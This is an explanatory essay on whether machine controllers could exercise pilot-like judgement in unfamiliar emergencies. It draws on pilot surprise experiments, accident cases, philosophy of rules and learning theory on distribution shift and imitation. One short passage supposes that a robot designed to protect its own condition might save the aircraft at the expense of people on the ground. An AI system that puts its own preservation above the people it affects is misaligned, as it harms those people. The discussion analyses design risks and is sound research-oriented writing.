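Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots used a simulator to test 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on abnormal events including a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those practised in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised their 2013 paper on the experiment in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

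The pilots already knew the right responses, so they probably struggled to recognise which one to use. Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from surprise itself.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues isolated the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The pilots first practised recoveries. In one test, they knew a stall was coming. In the other, they believed a new experiment on spatial disorientation had begun, and the stall came just after the researchers had asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise test first.

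| Part of the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when warned (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Lowering the nose before correcting a roll | 16 | 6 |
| Lowering the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Using the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer standards when surprised, and none met more. Surprise made pilots much less likely to follow the procedure, but in this case they all still recovered the aircraft, and the average height loss increased only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet.

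Landman and colleagues explain the result with the idea of a frame, a mental structure that a person uses to understand what is happening and what to look for. A surprised pilot has to replace the wrong frame before choosing an action. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. The pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise test, so fear is unlikely to explain the difference.

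### What varied practice teaches

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. They had 20 other airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and did not say beforehand what would go wrong.

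The main test combined the two failures. The right engine gradually lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The controls could counteract the unequal thrust only above about 80 knots, when enough air was flowing over them. A pilot therefore had to land faster than usual or use very little power on the way down, and neither group had practised this.

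Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

A separate test used a fault unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator whose reading gradually fell further below the true speed. The pilots who identified the fault took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, which was not a significant difference. With only nine measured times in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit from varied practice.

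Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how power, speed and control affect one another, rather than how to handle surprises in general. Engineers hope for a similar effect when they train controllers with domain randomization. The main test came soon after the practice, so the result does not show how long the advantage would last. The test also combined failures the pilots had met separately, so it provides little evidence of how they would handle an entirely new kind of fault.

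### Stress and Air France 447

Pilots in a simulator know they cannot die, whereas crews in real emergencies may be afraid. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), describes how fear can interfere with thinking. A challenge can improve performance as long as people believe they can manage it. Once they doubt this, anxiety takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. Anxiety also makes attention harder to control, so an alarm can distract a pilot from a more important task.

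Anxiety weakens the abilities that improvised judgement depends on, but it affects well-practised skills less because they need little attention. People under stress also consider fewer alternatives and share less information with their colleagues.

The review also classifies 212 crew errors from 12 airline accidents. In the largest group, 50 errors, crews failed to understand or correctly assess the situation. Poor management of competing tasks accounted for 36 errors, and forgotten actions for 36 more. Only 16 were poor decisions or choices of action, and 10 were faults in physically carrying out an action. Dismukes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure and uncertainty. They also note that few controlled studies have tested expert pilots under stress.

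The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a clear example of a crew failing to understand its situation. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic at night, making the readings unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, and a procedure existed for unreliable airspeed. But one of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, yet the crew never identified the stall, and the co-pilot kept the nose high for most of the fall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

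No recording can show how much of the crew's failure was due to stress. They needed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled and use a known recovery technique. The automatic system had handed over control as soon as its speed readings became unreliable, so the accident does not simply show a human failing where a machine would have succeeded.

Most airlines have since changed their training to simulate what happened on the A330, according to Inside Science. Landman told the publication that pilots with varied experience would probably cope best, because they have more elaborate frames to draw on.

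Training can also address the reaction itself. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a trial in which 40 volunteer pilots from the airline KLM learned a simple technique to use after a sudden shock. They became better at gathering information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, but the researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition to keep the technique effective. The results are ratings of the pilots' behaviour, so they do not show how many accidents the technique would prevent.

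### Counting the accidents that pilots prevent

Accident records can make people look worse than they are, because investigators study failures much more closely than successes. A NASA team tried to correct for this in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), calculating that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each time human error contributes to an accident. ALPA, the pilots' union that published the article in its magazine, opposes reducing airline crews below two.

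The calculation is short. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident. Observers' data suggest that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, which gives about 125,800 interventions. The team's result follows if human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents:

629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000.

Both percentages appear in an earlier NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), which gives the share of accidents involving human error as "up to 80%". A lower share would make the ratio larger. At 50 per cent, for example, it would be about 252,000.

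But a pilot who manages a malfunction has not necessarily prevented a crash. One who switches from a failed instrument to a working spare, for example, might have landed safely without doing so. Estimating how many accidents pilots prevent therefore requires another number, *q*, the share of these malfunctions that would have caused an accident if the pilots had not acted. The ratio of prevented accidents to those involving human error is then about 157,000 × *q*, which is about 157 if *q* is one in a thousand and about 0.16 if it is one in a million. The NASA team, which presented its figure as a thought exercise, did not estimate *q*.

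Even a reliable value of *q* would not show whether a machine could replace the pilots, because the designers of a pilotless aircraft would automate the responses to many common malfunctions. They would need to know how often pilots prevent accidents that those automatic responses could not. Holbrook and colleagues report that crews recover seamlessly from most malfunctions, which suggests that much of the work of handling them is routine.

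Holbrook and colleagues have a stronger objection to the opposite argument. Uber had cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths when it argued for making its planned air taxis fully autonomous as quickly as possible. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, removing people would not necessarily prevent 80 per cent of them, because people also prevent other accidents. Holbrook and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of the Second World War engineers who wanted to put armour where returning bombers had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back.

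Everyday flying may also involve more adjustment than the written procedures suggest. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published height and route for their arrival. The data do not show why, though some crews may have been avoiding storms. Such adjustments are very different from inventing a response to an unknown failure.

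### When experience runs out

One fire described in the interviews by Klein and colleagues, at an oil pumping station, was far beyond the commanders' experience and burned for about a week before firefighters contained it. Commanders relied on recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points in this fire, compared with 117 of 134 in all the other incidents. At the other 12, they compared options or constructed new ones, usually in groups and sometimes over several hours. They eventually brought in consultants.

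People can keep working on a problem after their experience stops being useful, but they do it more slowly and with more help. Workers on a burning oil installation may have enough time and help to do this, but pilots whose engines have all failed do not. Most of the evidence that people can improvise quickly comes from problems they partly recognise.

The gap between nine landings and two suggests that training makes a large difference when known faults occur with new timings or in new combinations. The experiments offer much less evidence about new kinds of fault, and none required pilots to give up their original goal for another. Evidence that people can change goals in an emergency comes mainly from individual cases, such as Dodge's escape fire and the landing on the Hudson. These cases show that some people can do so within a minute or so, but not how many could.

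A fair standard for a machine would therefore be what trained crews usually achieve when an emergency surprises them. That standard is lower for known faults than the famous rescues suggest, and better training could raise it. Nobody has measured it for emergencies that require crews to change their goal.

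## Philosophical arguments about rules and judgement

Comparing machines with ordinary crews assumes that both could in principle do the same job. Some philosophers have argued that machines could not, because judgement differs in kind from following rules, however many rules there are. The oldest versions of this argument predate computers and concern doctors, judges and lawmakers.

### The regress argument

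In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule. He argued that a rule for applying rules would itself take judgement to apply, as would any further rule. He concluded that judgement is a talent "which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A doctor may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still not see which one fits a particular patient. The airline pilots who knew every correct response but struggled when practised emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways had roughly this difficulty.

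In the 1940s the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against the theory that an action is intelligent because the person first considers the right instructions. People can consider instructions cleverly or stupidly, so considering them intelligently would first require another act of intelligent consideration, and nobody could ever begin. Some later philosophers reply that a situation can trigger a person's knowledge of what to do without any deliberation. Julia Tanney objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that such a mechanism leaves the person's success unexplained.

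Ludwig Wittgenstein posed a puzzle about examples in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to add 2 repeatedly and passes every test up to 1,000. Asked to continue, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. A further explanation might not help, because he could misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein thought that people eventually stop interpreting and just act as they were trained to, as they do when they follow a signpost.

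In *Acting Automatically* (2023), Hertzberg uses a regress argument to conclude only that some skills must work without instructions. Someone following written instructions must already know, for example, what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill needed its own instructions, the series of instructions would never end.

In a computer, the regress of rules for applying rules stops at the hardware, which carries out instructions without interpreting them. An autopilot's designers have already settled which sensor readings count as an engine failure, so the program always returns an answer about whether the rule applies, although the answer may be wrong. The regress argument therefore shows that the program depends on judgements its designers made before they knew what the emergency would be, but not that a machine must act badly in one.

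### When the general rule is wrong

Aristotle was more concerned with faults in the rules themselves. He argues in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to use general terms, so they will sometimes give the wrong result in a case the lawmaker overlooked. A judge should then say what "the legislator himself would have said had he been present", a correction Aristotle called equity. The *Rhetoric*, in *The Complete Aristotle*, gives the example of a law about wounding. A lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon, so the lawmaker uses broad wording. A man who strikes somebody while wearing a ring may then be guilty of armed assault by the letter of the law, a result nobody intended.

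The captain of Flight 1549 did something similar when he started the auxiliary power unit early. Airbus had put that step late in a checklist meant for much higher altitudes, and its engineers would presumably have moved it up if they had been planning for an emergency at 2,800 feet.

Aristotle called the ability to decide well in particular cases practical wisdom. He thought it took long experience, and that this is why young people can excel at geometry without having it. He also distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any goal, good or bad, because a practically wise person must also have the right goal.

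This distinction also applies to learned controllers. Designers write a reward formula in advance and in general terms, as lawmakers write a law, and training makes the controller clever at whatever the formula scores. In the imagined case of the jet whose engine stops 30 kilometres from the only runway, equity would mean asking why the designers rewarded runway landings. They did so because they wanted the people on board to survive, but a controller trained only on the score has no way to work that out.

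A language model might well infer what the designers would have said, since it has trained on a great deal of writing about what people want and why they make rules. So Aristotle's argument holds against a machine with a fixed and narrow reward, but it doesn't obviously apply to machines in general.

### Expertise without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, went further than Kant and argued that experts in action do not use rules at all. Both taught at Berkeley, and the US Air Force funded their work on how pilots acquire skill.

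In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) describe a novice pilot as applying rules to things anybody could recognise, such as an instrument reading. A competent pilot sees patterns that only experience reveals, such as being too high on the approach, and knows guidelines for correcting them. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation and notices mainly what matters to the current aim. For example, this pilot ignores the terrain beyond the far end of the runway while the landing is going well, but the terrain becomes crucial if the pilot may have to abandon the landing and climb away. Experts have met so many situations that each one normally prompts its own response. The fifth stage, mastery, adds only moments of complete absorption. Pilots reported that they eventually stopped feeling that they were operating an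 aircraft and felt that they were just flying. If they reflected on what they were doing, they flew worse.

*The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models of Aircraft Pilot Emergency Response Behavior* (1979) cites an Air Force study of how pilots scan their instruments. Instructors found wrong readings faster and more accurately than students. The students appeared to scan in a systematic pattern, but the researchers could detect no pattern in the instructors' scanning.

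Experts might still be using rules unconsciously. The brothers thought this implausible, because skilled performance differs so much in style and quality from a beginner's. But people have little access to how their brains produce an action, so a pilot's unawareness of any rule is weak evidence that there isn't one. The 1979 report also pointed to chess programs, which played worse than grandmasters despite examining three million sequences of moves, compared with a grandmaster's 200 or so. Chess programs have since beaten the best human players, at first largely by searching even more positions, so a machine can evidently reach expert results by a method that no human expert uses.

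The most important part of the 1979 report for unfamiliar emergencies is a short section on exceptions. When no remembered situation fits, the pilot studies the instruments and uses theoretical principles from training to work out what has failed. In another case, the pilot recognises the failure and knows what the aircraft should do, but the controls are damaged, so the pilot has to work out which movements will make it do that. The crew of Flight 232 were in much the same position ten years later.

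By the brothers' own account, experts rely on intuition in situations like those they have met before and return to deliberate reasoning in situations their experience doesn't cover. Klein's fire commanders followed the same pattern at the burning oil pumping station. The claim that expert intuition will let people outdo machines in entirely new emergencies therefore contradicts the theory.

### Networks trained on examples

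A learned controller maps situations directly to actions through arithmetic on adjustable numbers, without written rules of conduct, so it looks more like the Dreyfus expert than the Dreyfus novice. Kant also accepted that examples and practice sharpen judgement, but he doubted that they could make up for a lack of natural talent.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) accepted that their objection to written rules did not apply to neural networks. They still had doubts about how a network extends its training to new cases. They retold a story, which they called a legend, about an army network that learned to spot tanks among trees. It did well until the researchers tested it on new photographs. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

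The argument does not depend on whether this happened. Networks have so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of training examples do not determine them all. Two networks can therefore give the same answers to every training case but completely different answers to a new one, because they began with different settings or their designers represented the inputs differently. Wittgenstein's pupil similarly gave the expected answers to the sums he was trained on, but unexpected answers to new ones.

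The imagined jet, with its steep 9:1 glide in the landing configuration, shows how this could kill people. Suppose that in every practice run it circled until it passed through 2,000 feet about 5.5 kilometres from the runway, and then changed to the landing configuration, which brought it down exactly on the threshold. One controller might have learned to change when the runway comes within range of the steeper glide. Another might have learned to change at 2,000 feet. Their practice flights would look identical. If the engine then stops at 1,500 feet with the runway 5 kilometres ahead, the first controller waits and reaches it. The second is already below 2,000 feet, so it changes immediately, glides

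1,500 feet × 9 = 13,500 feet ≈ 4.1 kilometres,

and hits the ground almost 900 metres short.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus noticed that human experts usually agree about a new situation even though each has learned from different experiences. They thought this was because teachers first give students a theory of the subject, so later experience modifies brains that already have something in common. They suggested training networks in the same order but admitted that nobody knew how. They also thought that a network would need a brain's size and architecture, and a human upbringing, to judge similarity between cases as people do. That requirement seems too strong for flying. A controller needs to judge similarity in a way that suits the aircraft and the air, and people sometimes judge it wrongly, as the pilots did when they added power to a failing aircraft and made it harder to control.

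The remaining part of the objection is still serious, because good performance on practised cases does not by itself determine what a controller will do in a new one. Only theory and experiment can establish how much trained networks diverge.

### Reckoning and uncertainty

In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, who taught at the University of Toronto, distinguished judgement from reckoning, his term for what computers do. Judgement, in the words of a University of Toronto summary, is "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, the obstacle for machines is the way programs engage with the world, and more computing power would not remove it.

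An airspeed indicator roughly illustrates Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement. A system that only reckons treats the reading as the speed, while someone who judges cares about the aircraft itself and treats the reading as a report that could be false. But Kochenderfer's system only reckons, and it still discounts a sudden drop to zero, so in that case it does what Smith wanted from judgement. His distinction is more convincing when a sensor fails in a way that nobody modelled, because the program may have no basis for discounting the reading.

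Smith's definition also excludes much of what people do in emergencies. Fire commanders mostly act on quick recognition rather than deliberation, and frightened crews are rarely dispassionate. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception "highly idealized". She allows that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but is less sure than Smith what it implies about when to use AI. An airline choosing between a machine and an ordinary crew would have the same difficulty applying Smith's standard, because the crew might not meet it either.

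Missy Cummings makes a more testable claim. She orders Rasmussen's levels by how uncertain the task is, and argues that machines do well where uncertainty is low and fail where it is highest, so people must take over there. But "uncertainty" covers two different problems. One is unpredictable events whose usual range is known, such as gusts of wind. Engineers know how strong gusts tend to be, and a computer can allow for thousands of them better than a pilot can. The other is a situation whose possible outcomes nobody has listed, such as when all the control surfaces on a DC-10 stopped moving.

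Her claim is more convincing for the second problem, though people also do worse there. To show that people should take over, she would need evidence that machines get worse faster than people do. Her position is therefore a prediction about technology that later machines could overturn, as she concedes with the words "for now".

### Having something at stake

A different argument is that machines cannot judge because nothing matters to them. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that understanding even an ordinary story takes some grasp of what matters to people, and that a system without concerns of its own could not have that grasp.

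In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that would have to look after their own condition, much as living things do. Living bodies must keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, and feelings register how well they are doing. Man and Damasio suggested making the robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. They hoped that this would provide a source of motivation and a new way to evaluate behaviour. Because the proposal was only for a design, it offers no evidence that such a robot would cope better in an emergency.

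Dreyfus and Dreyfus advised flight instructors to tell trainee pilots "You are…" instead of "The plane is…", because they expected emotional involvement to make the lesson last longer. They described how to test this by measuring trainees' stress, but gave no results. In 1992 they saw no obvious reason why neural networks should fail at chess, where biological needs hardly matter. Holding a damaged aircraft level may be closer to chess in this respect than choosing whom to put at risk by landing on a road.

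Fear, however, also makes people worse at improvising, and good judgement doesn't seem to require personal danger. Surgeons and air traffic controllers make life-and-death decisions without being in danger themselves, as do pilots in simulators. But surgeons do care about their patients, and a defender of Haugeland could say that he meant this kind of caring.

Caring could matter in an emergency because it supplies another goal when the official one can't be met. A captain who can't reach a runway still wants everyone to live. But designers would have to choose carefully what a machine should care about. A pilot is usually on board with the passengers, so self-preservation tends to protect them too. A robot that valued its own condition might protect the aircraft at the expense of people on the ground. The useful part of the argument from stakes is therefore close to Aristotle's point about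 having the right goal, and neither argument shows that the machine must be able to suffer.

### Whether only the action matters

Many engineers and pilots would find these arguments beside the point. AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?* calls it "utterly irrelevant" whether a computer thinks as a person does, as long as it does intelligent things. The column adds that human pilots' thinking leads to disasters, for example when they wrongly believe they have enough fuel. It also describes a contest in which an algorithm beat a skilled F-16 pilot in all five dogfights, although the pilot learned enough to survive longer as the fights went on.

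This reply is hard to reject when the action has already happened. If a machine lands an aircraft safely, the passengers have no reason to mind that it was only reckoning. Smith could still deny that the machine had judgement in his sense, but his objection would concern the machine's status as a thinker rather than the passengers' safety.

The condition that the computer does intelligent things is difficult to check before an emergency, because nobody can yet observe the action. An airline has to predict it from past behaviour. For pilots, the airline can use more than their own record. They have much the same brains and training as other pilots, some of whom have faced strange emergencies, and they can explain their reasoning, though not always accurately. Even so, the prediction is often poor, as the experiments on surprise showed. For a new computer controller, there may be no similar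 systems that have faced such emergencies.

How a machine reaches its decisions can therefore matter even to someone who cares only about results, because it helps predict what the machine will do next. A thousand more practice landings from above 3,000 feet would not distinguish the two controllers in the imagined jet. An engineer who discovered that one of them was responding to a height of 2,000 feet could predict the crash without a test flight. A single simulated failure at 1,500 feet would also reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to run that test.

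## What learning theory says about unseen conditions

The two controllers in the imagined jet behaved identically during practice but differently at 1,500 feet. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well rules learned from examples work on new cases. It gives some of the conditions under which good practice results carry over to those cases.

The classic theorems of learning theory cover new cases from the training distribution. If a learner finds a rule that fits enough independent examples, the rule will very probably make few mistakes on further examples from the same source. Aaronson, Lee and Li point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that these theorems cannot explain why learners succeed even in easy cases outside that distribution. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red.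 The training data do not rule out a network that swaps the two labels when that pixel is yellow, although nobody seriously expects this to happen.

### A limit on error in new conditions

The best-known theorem about changed conditions concerns rules that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to change to the landing configuration now. Let *e*(*h*) be the share of wrong answers that a rule *h* gives in the training conditions, and *e*′(*h*) its share in the new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

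*e*′(*h*) ≤ *e*(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Two rules that the learner could have chosen may disagree more often in one set of conditions than in the other. The distance between the training conditions and the new ones, *d*, is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. The incompatibility term, λ, is the smallest total of *e*(*h*) and *e*′(*h*) that any available rule can achieve.

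The jet's two controllers never disagree in practice, but they always disagree just after an engine failure at 1,500 feet with the runway 5 kilometres ahead. The gap between these disagreement rates is 1, so ½*d* is also 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the error in such failures is at most 100 per cent, which is true of any error rate.

A new kind of fault can also make λ large. In an extreme case, a bent tail would leave every instrument reading unchanged but reverse every correct answer. Any rule that was right about a training case would then be wrong about the matching new one. Its error rates on the training cases and the new cases would add up to 1, so λ would be 1.

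Engineers can estimate *d* without knowing the correct answers. They collect readings from both sets of conditions and train a program to tell them apart, and the better it does, the larger *d* is. This is practical for a spam filter that has to work for a new user, an example Ben-David and colleagues give, because the user's inbox supplies plenty of new emails. The estimate needs a margin for chance, which is

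4√[(2*v* ln 2*m* + ln(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of independent readings from each set of conditions, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and *v* measures how flexible the available rules are. (Formally, *v* is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way.) Even for very simple rules with *v* = 3, and with δ = 0.05, 10,000 readings leave a margin of about 0.32. With 500 readings the margin is above 1.

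Before an emergency, there are no readings from it. Once it begins, a crew or controller has readings from one aircraft, and readings taken a fraction of a second apart are far from independent. The incompatibility term, λ, is even harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers in the new conditions. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally cannot be estimated without those answers.

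### Guarantees under other assumptions

Stavropoulos improves the limit by changing the learner's training objective. Earlier guarantees of this type included a term for the lowest error that any available rule could achieve in training, and the new one removes that term. It keeps λ and a distance similar to *d*, and still requires independent samples from both sets of conditions.

The same paper studies learners that must either produce a rule whose error stays within the guarantee or reject the new conditions. Such a learner must accept when the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, but it may reject in any other case, so a learner that rejected every emergency would satisfy the definition. This could be acceptable for a medical scanner that can refer a patient to a doctor, but an aircraft that has lost its engines still has to be landed if its controller rejects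 the conditions.

Aaronson and colleagues consider the distance condition in Ben-David's theorem far too strict, because it can treat a change in one irrelevant pixel as a complete change of conditions. Their own theorem covers rules that use only a few features of the input. With enough examples, every such rule that fits the training data will also work in new conditions, as long as the features used by that rule and by the correct one keep the same distribution. All the other features can change arbitrarily.

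For the jet, this could justify confidence after a change in cabin temperature or runway colour. It gives no guarantee for the failure at 1,500 feet, because height matters to both controllers and that height never occurred during practice. Preferring rules with few features might even lead to choosing the fatal controller, which uses only height, over the one that also uses distance to the runway.

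### How an imitator's mistakes accumulate

A controller's own errors create some of the unfamiliar conditions it faces. If a controller trained on recordings of an expert makes a slightly wrong turn, it ends up in a position the expert was never in, so the recordings may not contain a suitable action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), fitting an expert's data can confirm a match with the expert only near the paths the expert took.

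Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of decisions in the task. Each moment costs between 0 and 1. If *J*(π) is the expected total cost of the imitator's policy π, and *J*(π\*) is the expert's, then

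*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + ε*T*².

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the imitator makes a mistake in about one run in ten. If each mistake spoiled only one moment, the expected number of spoiled moments would be ε*T* = 0.1. But if the imitator never recovers, one mistake can spoil up to 100 moments, and the upper limit on the expected number is ε*T*² = 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to 40.

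Some problems come close to this limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a task in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. For the same ε and *T*, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, roughly half the quadratic limit.

They also show that the growth depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let *u* be the most that a wrong action would add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *u*ε*T*, where ε is now measured in the situations that the imitator gets itself into. In cruise, an expert can easily correct a small heading error, so *u* is low. For a glider that has turned towards an airport it cannot reach, *u* may be almost as large as *T*.

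Their training method, DAgger, reduces ε in those situations. The imitator flies, an expert says what the right action would have been at each point, and the imitator trains again on the enlarged set of examples. This requires an expert who knows the right action, and no such expert existed for the loss of all hydraulics on a DC-10 before Flight 232.

Later work found both better and worse cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's need only grow linearly with the length of the task, even if the learner can't consult the expert during training. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one policy throughout the task and that one of the policies it could learn matches the expert exactly. Training must also use the logarithmic loss,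 a measure of error that heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.

An imitator can realistically match an expert exactly when choosing between a few buttons, but hardly when moving a control stick that can take any position. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the imitator's error in such continuous tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance, if the imitator's actions vary smoothly with the situation and contain no complicated randomness. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and an imitator that copies the expert well enough for both will destabilise one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem, including demonstrations covering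 a wider range of situations and imitators that commit to several actions at a time.

Robot designers already use the second method, known as action chunking. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used 90 simulated tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations, to test why it helps. A policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did as well as chunking or better, partly because people's own actions lag behind what they see. But a method that relies on older observations could be dangerous just after a fault, when the newest readings matter most.

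### Robustness to a changed machine

These results about imitation assume that the machine still works as it did in the demonstrations. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) also try to cover changes in the machine. Their co-author Naira Hovakimyan had worked on the plans for the "Sully factor" autopilot. The team's design has two layers. The upper layer learns to match both the expert's actions and how those actions would change in a slightly different situation. The lower layer compares the machine's movement with a model's prediction and adds commands to cancel the difference.

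In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) add safety requirements and train the upper layer against the worst conditions within a fixed distance of the expert's path. This distance is roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution of positions and speeds into another. They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe regions.

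The guarantees assume that the designers know the basic equations of motion, that the expert's control keeps small disturbances small, and that the unknown effects are mild enough for the true behaviour to stay within ρ. In both papers' equations, the unknown effects depend on the machine's state, and sometimes on time, but not on the command. The equations could therefore describe unexpected drag that increases with speed, but not a bent tail, which changes what a roll command does. This makes the method better suited to new values of known disturbances than to new kinds of fault.

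### Inferring a hidden fault

A controller that receives only the current readings may be unable to distinguish a bent tail from an intact one. If it also has a record of its recent commands and how the aircraft responded, it can estimate which is more likely. This can also reduce λ, because one rule can then give different outputs for the two aircraft.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update the probabilities. If *f* is a possible fault and *r* is the recent record of commands and responses, then

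P(*f* | *r*) = P(*r* | *f*) P(*f*) ÷ Σ P(*r* | *k*) P(*k*).

P(*f*) is the prior probability, which the controller assigns to the fault before seeing the record. P(*r* | *f*) is the probability of the record if the aircraft has that fault, and P(*f* | *r*) is the updated probability of the fault. The sum runs over every condition *k* on the controller's list, including no fault.

Suppose the controller makes small test commands to roll left. With a bent tail, the nose drops after 80 per cent of them. With an intact tail, a gust pushes it down after 5 per cent. If these are the only two possibilities and the bent tail has a prior probability of 1 per cent, then one drop raises its probability to

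(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

If the gusts are independent, a second drop raises the probability to 72 per cent and a third to 98 per cent. Even a fault with a prior probability of one in a million would be about as likely as not after five drops. But if the prior is zero, the top of the fraction is always zero, whatever the record contains. After a hundred drops, the controller would still calculate a zero probability of tail damage and attribute the drops to very rough air.

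Designers could add an entry for "something else" with a small prior probability, but they would have to specify how likely each response is under that entry, which is difficult for a fault that nobody has described. If the entry's probability rose to 98 per cent, that would indicate that the other explanations were poor, but the controller still could not predict what the next command would do.

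A learned controller with a memory can approximate this kind of inference after training on many simulated faults, and the frequency of each fault in training acts roughly as its prior. The network does not apply Bayes' rule exactly, so omitting a fault from the simulator is not quite equivalent to giving it a prior of zero. The network might still respond sensibly to an omitted fault that resembles several in its training, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee this.

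### Noticing that something is new

Many designs add a detector that warns when an input is out-of-distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a detector trained only on familiar cases can be reliable in general. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and new cases that the problem allows.

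Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unseen conditions reliably if the problem allows every combination of familiar and unseen conditions. The main difficulty is that the two can produce the same data. For example, an airspeed reading of 200 knots may come from a working sensor or from one that ice has blocked, and a detector that sees only the reading has to give the same answer for both.

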